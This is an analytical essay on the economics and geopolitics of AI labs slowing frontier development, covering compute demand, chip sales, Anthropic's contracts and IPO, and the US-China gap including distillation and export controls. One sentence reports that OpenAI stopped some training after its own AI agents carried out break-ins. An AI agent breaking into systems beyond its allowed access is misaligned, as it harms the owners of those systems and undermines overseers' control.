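If a lab uses a share $s$ of its computing for research and training, and cuts that part by a fraction $c$ while inference stays the same, its total demand for computing falls by $s \times c$. A cut of one fifth therefore lowers total demand by 13% when $s$ is two thirds, about Anthropic's share, and by 10% when $s$ is one half, as at OpenAI in 2025.

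For the measures labs took in 2026, $c$ was probably much smaller than one fifth. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared the cost of the runs that produced released models with developers' total spending on research and training. Epoch AI's high estimates for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that period, are 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 per chip per hour, or about $1.2 billion in total. That is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024. The chips needn't sit idle when a run like this is postponed or during a 14-day waiting period, and OpenAI's new monitoring needs additional chips.

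A lasting slowdown is different because the gap between planned and actual computing widens every year. Suppose a lab planned to quadruple its research computing each year, about as fast as OpenAI's total computing grew in 2024 and 2025, but only triples it. Research computing is 25% below plan after one year, 44% after two and 58% after three. If $s$ is two thirds, total demand is 17% below plan after the first year and 39% after the third. After three years, the lab still uses 27 times as much research computing as it did at the start. Suppliers' sales could therefore fall far short of what they expected while still growing.

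Frontier labs also account for only part of the demand for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five largest labs together probably had less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used 13% less, world demand would fall by 2–3%, or by at most about 7% if all five labs did the same.

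Chip makers would lose more than 7% of their sales, however, because they sell additions to the world's stock of chips. If the stock would otherwise grow by a fraction $g$ in a year, and a slowdown leaves it a fraction $x$ smaller than planned at the end of that year, sales fall by

$$x\,\frac{1+g}{g}$$

if old chips don't need replacing. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, which makes $g$ equal to 2, so a 7% shortfall would reduce that year's sales by about 10%. If the stock were growing by only 20% a year, the same shortfall would reduce them by 42%. Chip makers can therefore absorb a slowdown much more easily during a boom than after growth has levelled off. They will also depend more on the labs if OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding computing faster than everyone else.

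### Whether customers need newer models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue may depend less on new models than this figure suggests, since customers often switch to a new model because it is cheaper to use. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 had arrived six months later, many of those customers would probably have kept paying for Opus 5.

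Better evidence comes from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text Vercel processed in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of what Vercel's customers spent on models. These customers evidently send a lot of work to cheap models and pay much more for a better one when they need it.

How much extra customers will pay for a model depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind. If Anthropic stopped improving its models for four months while others continued, customers could download a model with the same abilities. Some would stay for reliability or convenience, but Anthropic would probably have to cut its prices. So a lab's revenue depends a good deal on its lead, even if customers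 don't much mind how fast the whole industry moves.

A slowdown may affect total spending on AI less than it affects a single lab's revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That condition may not hold, since a slowdown might also reduce the number of new uses that customers find.

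Anthropic could benefit from the extra time to earn revenue that Leung expects from a slowdown. If it had spent a fifth less on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, it would have saved about $1.2 billion. It kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so losing about $1.8 billion in sales, or 11% of its revenue, would have cancelled the saving.

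OpenAI had less to gain than Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference. That left about 33 cents of each dollar, before many other costs. Anthropic's 85 cents is slightly too high for a direct comparison because it excludes the cost of serving free users. Including that cost, at the highest estimate, would lower the figure to 81 cents.

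The September pledges worried some start-ups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI, Hornstein reported in The Information (*Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*). A start-up that has designed a product around abilities it expects from next year's models has more to lose than an office that uses Claude to draft letters. But worried customers may not cancel orders. Anthropic's third quarter ended only 18 days after Amodei's first essay, so its fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test of whether they do.

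### Share prices and budgets after 12 September

Chip shares had been falling well before Amodei's essay, and American ones were already 14% below their June level, according to The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*. On 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix each fell by more than 4%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by 13%, 凤凰网 reported. The main American chip index fell by 6% over five days, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*.

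Memory prices, which analysts at Bank of America watch as a sign of demand for AI equipment, didn't change over those five days, so investors seem to have marked down the shares without any fall in orders. But orders usually change more slowly than share prices, so a few days of steady memory prices can't rule out a later drop in orders.

Interest rates may also explain part of the fall in share prices. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate on 16 September, and that the yield on ten-year government bonds had recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centres, whether or not AI development slows.

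The largest buyers of chips kept to their plans. In September, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend more than $1 trillion on capex in 2027. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported that after the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were going ahead with very large spending plans, and Microsoft said its capex would accelerate. October projections for these four companies and Oracle came to nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Because the September and October projections cover different groups of companies, comparing them can't show a small change, but a large cut would have been obvious.

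Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell by about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record. The company's free cash flow had become more negative, and investors worried that it was spending too much. Share prices were therefore a misleading measure of budgets that week.

Anthropic's own listing gives mixed evidence. Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and they still paid $83 a share, above the $70–78 range it had first proposed. It sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These investors evidently didn't consider the delay a serious threat to the business. Another $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, but this investment is weaker evidence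 because most of these companies profit from Anthropic's spending on chips.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* gives several explanations for the fall, including a wider drop in technology shares, the number of new shares and how the banks allocated them. None of these has much to do with pacing, and Amodei didn't publish his second essay until 30 November.

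### What long contracts do

Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it had decided on 12 September 2026 to buy less, most of the effect would have appeared in deliveries between September 2027 and March 2028. Spending in late 2026 mainly reflects what the company expected in 2025, so it is almost no evidence of whether a slowdown would reduce spending.

Many of the orders are also hard to cancel. These are the largest deals with fixed terms that Tom's Hardware found in the prospectus:

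| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | After five years | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
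| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum amounts even if it leaves the computing unused, so for now it can't save most of the $1.2 billion that doing less research would otherwise save. Broadcom's $161 billion also helps explain why Tan was so calm in September. His company will receive the rent whether Anthropic uses the chips for a new model or an old one, as long as Anthropic can pay.

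Anthropic could cut spending most quickly by ending its contract with SpaceXAI, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it planned to use much less computing and had no customers waiting for that capacity, it could leave the contract by the middle of that year. SpaceXAI would then have to find another tenant. One lab's spare chips can quickly go to another, as they did when SpaceXAI rented a whole data centre to Anthropic instead of using it for its own models. Finding a tenant would be harder if every lab were cutting back.

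Fixed bills are harder to pay when a company sells less than it planned. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. An amended prospectus put the company's revenue at about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Partner fees and marketing take roughly 19% of revenue, so Anthropic would need about $127 billion a year to cover them and the computing deals. Revenue would reach that level in less than two quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but would take nearly seven if growth slowed to 10%.

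Suppose Anthropic expects revenue of $150 billion in a year when its computing costs $103 billion, and plans to have about $18 billion left for staff and everything else. If customers spend only $120 billion, a fifth less than expected, Anthropic will be about $6 billion short before paying any salaries, because its computing will still cost $103 billion.

Anthropic is obligated to pay billions for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

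Anthropic isn't close to default. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and owed $69.8 billion on its commitments over the following 12 months. It could have paid that amount without selling anything, and its listing then brought in about $79 billion more. The risk of default comes later, since its total commitments are about $895 billion.

These contracts protect suppliers from a slowdown for a while, but they give a lab a strong reason not to slow down. Once Anthropic has to pay for the chips anyway, it saves little by training less, and releasing a model late could lose it customers whose revenue it needs to pay for them. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei promised at the listing that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according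 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The cash makes that promise easier to keep in 2027 than after most of the deliveries have arrived.

### The wider economy

Like Mahaney, Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial company Ameriprise, worries about what spending cuts would do to financial markets. "If we see AI development slow, that means capex is likely to slow," he said, adding that investors would have to lower their profit expectations for the whole industry. The pauses of 2026 didn't test this, because the labs moved staff and delayed runs without announcing that they would spend less.

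Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, thinks some restraint could make the boom last longer. He argues that if money is harder to raise, companies will choose their projects more carefully and be less likely to build too much. But he was writing about limits on finance, electricity and political support for data centres. Delaying a training run for safety reasons doesn't make anyone choose building projects more carefully, so his argument supports pacing only if pacing also leads companies to order less.

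Oxford Economics also expects slower construction to reduce demand for chips, ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. That would partly offset the harm to growth and help companies borrowing to build.

The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). That is small compared with Bloomberg Economics' estimate that AI investment accounted for about half of the country's roughly 2% growth over the past year. One likely reason is that much of the equipment comes from abroad, so Taiwan and South Korea would lose more of the production. A pullback also wouldn't necessarily stop all investment.

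Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects builders to finish data centres they have already started, which would spread the effect over time. He thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services stays firm, but Leung and Saglimbene disagree with each other about whether it would without faster progress. Brown also warned that falling share prices could make households spend less. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August that the Nasdaq 100 index could fall by as much as half if AI spending didn't pay off. A fall of that size could do more damage than the lost construction.

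Even if investment clearly fell, it might be hard to tell whether pacing was the cause. Capital Economics already forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, when the orders that labs placed after Amodei's essays will arrive. Investigators would need to check whether labs cancelled orders or placed smaller ones, and what reasons they gave at the time.

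## Whether rivals would make up the lost progress

When a leading lab slows down, the world waits longer for a new capability only until some other lab gets there. Suppose the leader postpones a capability by $d$ months, and its nearest rival is $g$ months behind and carries on as before. The date at which the capability first exists anywhere then slips by

$$\min(d, g)$$

months. A lab that leads by two months and stops for six delays the capability by two months. If every American lab slows down, the nearest rival is probably Chinese and $g$ is larger. If the United States and China slow down together, the delay depends on how far behind everyone else is, and on whether either country cheats.

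### When one company holds back

Google kept releasing Gemini models in autumn 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Despite these releases, Google hadn't taken the lead by late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

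Google's autumn releases are a poor test of whether rivals make up lost progress. Google probably did much of the training for those models before September, and the model whose pretraining Anthropic postponed wouldn't have reached customers before 2027. Google evidently didn't stop when its rivals did, but we can't tell from its releases whether it gained ground on their unreleased models.

One company's restraint may gain slightly more time than the formula suggests, because labs learn from each other. Epoch AI says one lab's breakthrough can prompt others to try the same thing once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If the leader never runs the experiment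 that leads to a breakthrough, its rivals have to find the idea themselves. This probably matters little among the top American labs, which can afford to try most ideas anyway.

### Whether rivals copy restraint

Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top" suggests that rivals might not make up the lost progress, because a rival that copies a company's restraint won't cancel its effect. Amodei writes that customers, the media and job candidates can all spread good practice, and that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. But he refers to the practice only as "X", so readers can't check which practices spread this way.

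Some practices have spread between companies. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its own framework in May 2024. Sam Altman almost immediately promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed up its assessors two months later, though on narrower terms.

Labs can also follow each other in loosening their rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also made its restraint depend partly on what its competitors did. Both companies faced the same competition, so neither necessarily copied the other.

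The practices that spread did little to slow research. A lab can publish a framework and host an evaluator without delaying the training of any model. OpenAI did stop some training in 2026, but it was responding to its own agents' break-ins, not Anthropic's example. Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a better test of whether rivals follow, because it takes at least some time away from capability research. At the start of December, it was only a few days old, and it was too early to tell whether anyone would.

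### If every American lab slowed down

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in the summer the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

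All these comparisons measure from a model's release date. American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. In a December analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

A common fear is that if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would continue at their present speed and overtake them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argues that today's gap can't settle this, because Chinese labs get some of their progress from American ones. The relevant gap is the one that would remain after an American slowdown.

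The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to measure that dependence. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing in the past, that gap alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute also estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by copying from American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the gain from copying to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

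Most of the copying is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on another model's answers. Distillation has become more valuable as American labs have shifted to reinforcement learning, which now takes more than half of their computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese lab can learn from the results without repeating all the trial and error. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

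The same article describes an experiment in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. So the method works well, but because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the experiment can't show how much Chinese labs' progress depends on American models. The 6.5-month figure is based partly on evidence of this kind, which ChinaTalk calls scarce.

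The true figure is probably somewhat higher, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese labs also benefit in other ways from being behind. They can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price, and they hear which techniques worked.

### How much time a US slowdown could gain

A simple model shows why this dependence matters. Suppose American labs would have reached some capability in month 0. Chinese labs working alone would get there in month 13, and copying always halves the gap that would otherwise separate them from the Americans. If American labs arrive $d$ months late, with $d$ at most 13, Chinese labs arrive in month

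$$\frac{d+13}{2}$$

and so lose half a month for every month the Americans lose.

| US delay | Chinese labs arrive | US lead | First arrival slips by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6.5 | 6.5 months | 0 |
| 3 months | Month 8 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Month 9.5 | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Month 12.5 | Half a month | 12 months |
| 18 months | Month 13 | None | 13 months |

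If Chinese labs instead kept to their present schedule whatever the Americans did, they would arrive in month 6.5 in every row, and a US slowdown could gain at most 6.5 months. Their dependence on US progress roughly doubles the time the United States could gain by itself, to 13 months. That is only at the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, and it would use up the whole American lead.

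Milder measures would delay American labs much less. Eight legally required waits of 90 days each would delay American models by a little under five months if each new model made research 1.25 times as fast. American labs would still lead by about four months.

The 13-month figure could easily be off by several months in either direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) equated a tenfold computing advantage with a lead of one to two years, a more optimistic estimate than the institute's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at only 9 to 1, which would mean a lead of about ten months at the institute's rate.

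### Limits on computing and delays to releases

ChinaTalk expects limits on American labs' computing, or on their use of AI for research, to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing, so a lab that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. If a sixteenfold increase in computing, or four doublings, corresponds to 13 months of progress, halving the computing American labs use for development would delay their models by only about three months. To delay them by a year, a government would need a very tight limit, or one that fell further below the labs' plans each year.

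Parrack makes a similar calculation for research speed. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, but may do research only about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, a lab that halved its research computing would still work at about 70% of its former speed. Parrack concludes that American labs could match Chinese research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while American companies keep theirs separate. A single Chinese project with several labs' chips could then be a much closer rival to any one American lab.

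Waiting longer to release a model needn't delay its development, and Chinese labs can't easily distil a model they can't use. In ChinaTalk's example, if American labs held models back for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. The true gap between them would then stay about the same or grow.

The American lead could look smaller than it is when measured by public releases. In the model above, if Chinese labs had to wait until month 6 for an American AI model to copy, they would match it in month 9.5. The American lab would really be 9.5 months ahead, but only 3.5 months ahead by release date. Politicians who watched public rankings might conclude that safety testing was making America lose the race, even while its real lead was growing.

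### What could close the gap faster

Chinese labs might get more out of each chip than American labs do. DeepSeek is known for efficient methods, and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, said that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation. If Moonshot is right, Chinese labs made some of the progress credited to copying themselves, and that progress would continue through an American slowdown. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find better methods faster than labs with many, which can run more experiments. DeepSeek also publishes much of its work, so American labs can use its ideas too.

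Theft is a more serious problem because a lab that had secretly been ahead of everyone for six months could lose its lead overnight if a spy copied its model's weights. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that frontier labs weren't on track to protect themselves against a state. The risk of theft is an argument for slowing down as well as against it. A lead is of little use if others can easily steal it, and Amodei gave protecting weights as a reason for Anthropic's pretraining delay.

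American labs are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Even when a lab hides a model's reasoning, Chinese labs can train on the code the model writes and most of the steps it takes to write that code.

Stopping Chinese labs from copying American models would widen the gap but also make those labs less dependent. In the model, labs that can't copy arrive in month 13 whatever the Americans do, so a US slowdown would no longer slow them, though they would still take 13 months to overtake. Over a longer period they might become stronger competitors, which is partly why Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told staff in July not to distil rivals' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet, which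 paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. By his own account, ByteDance has since fallen behind, though it has other income to support it.

The supply of chips may matter more than any of this in 2027. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of its computing suitable for training the most advanced models. It also expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

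VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the curbs could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027. It also reports that Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if the company loses all its overseas computing. These forecasts come from unnamed people close to the companies, who may want the curbs relaxed. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president said publicly that training of its models would slow.

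Mint also cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Those chips are worse than Nvidia's and in limited supply, so a larger share of the Chinese market wouldn't necessarily give Chinese labs as much computing power as American ones. But export controls will probably restrain Chinese labs less as domestic chips improve. So the United States may find it easier to slow down alone in 2027 than a few years later.

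### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was the White House's AI adviser, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about losing even a month.

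The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's proposal, claiming it was meant to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and exclude China from governing AI (quoted in Alberto). The newspaper's view isn't a formal government position, but Amodei does want to keep export controls while asking China to cooperate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

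Some people in Washington say they would be more comfortable with pacing if the US lead over China were larger. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking them how large it would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China's other strengths keeps increasing the lead they want, although several of those strengths matter little in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. If no lead is ever large enough, widening it with better export controls won't bring about a slowdown.

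During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed on steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. In his second essay, published two months later, Amodei welcomes those steps but mentions no agreement to slow development. A hotline could help contain an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't require either country to delay training any model.

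A joint slowdown by the US and China could gain more time than an American one because Chinese labs wouldn't overtake American labs once the American lead ran out. It would also need much better ways to check that both countries were complying. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, funding research into verification, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another country's computing without its help. Until these tools are developed, the US would find it hard to tell whether China was keeping a promise to slow down, and China would have the same difficulty with American labs.

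Beijing might also restrain its own labs without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asked in July what the government would do when a Chinese lab built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Claude Mythos had led the White House to create something close to a licensing system. Chinese officials could license such a model, lock it down or let the lab release it. Licensing it or locking it down would restrain the lab but wouldn't necessarily slow its research.
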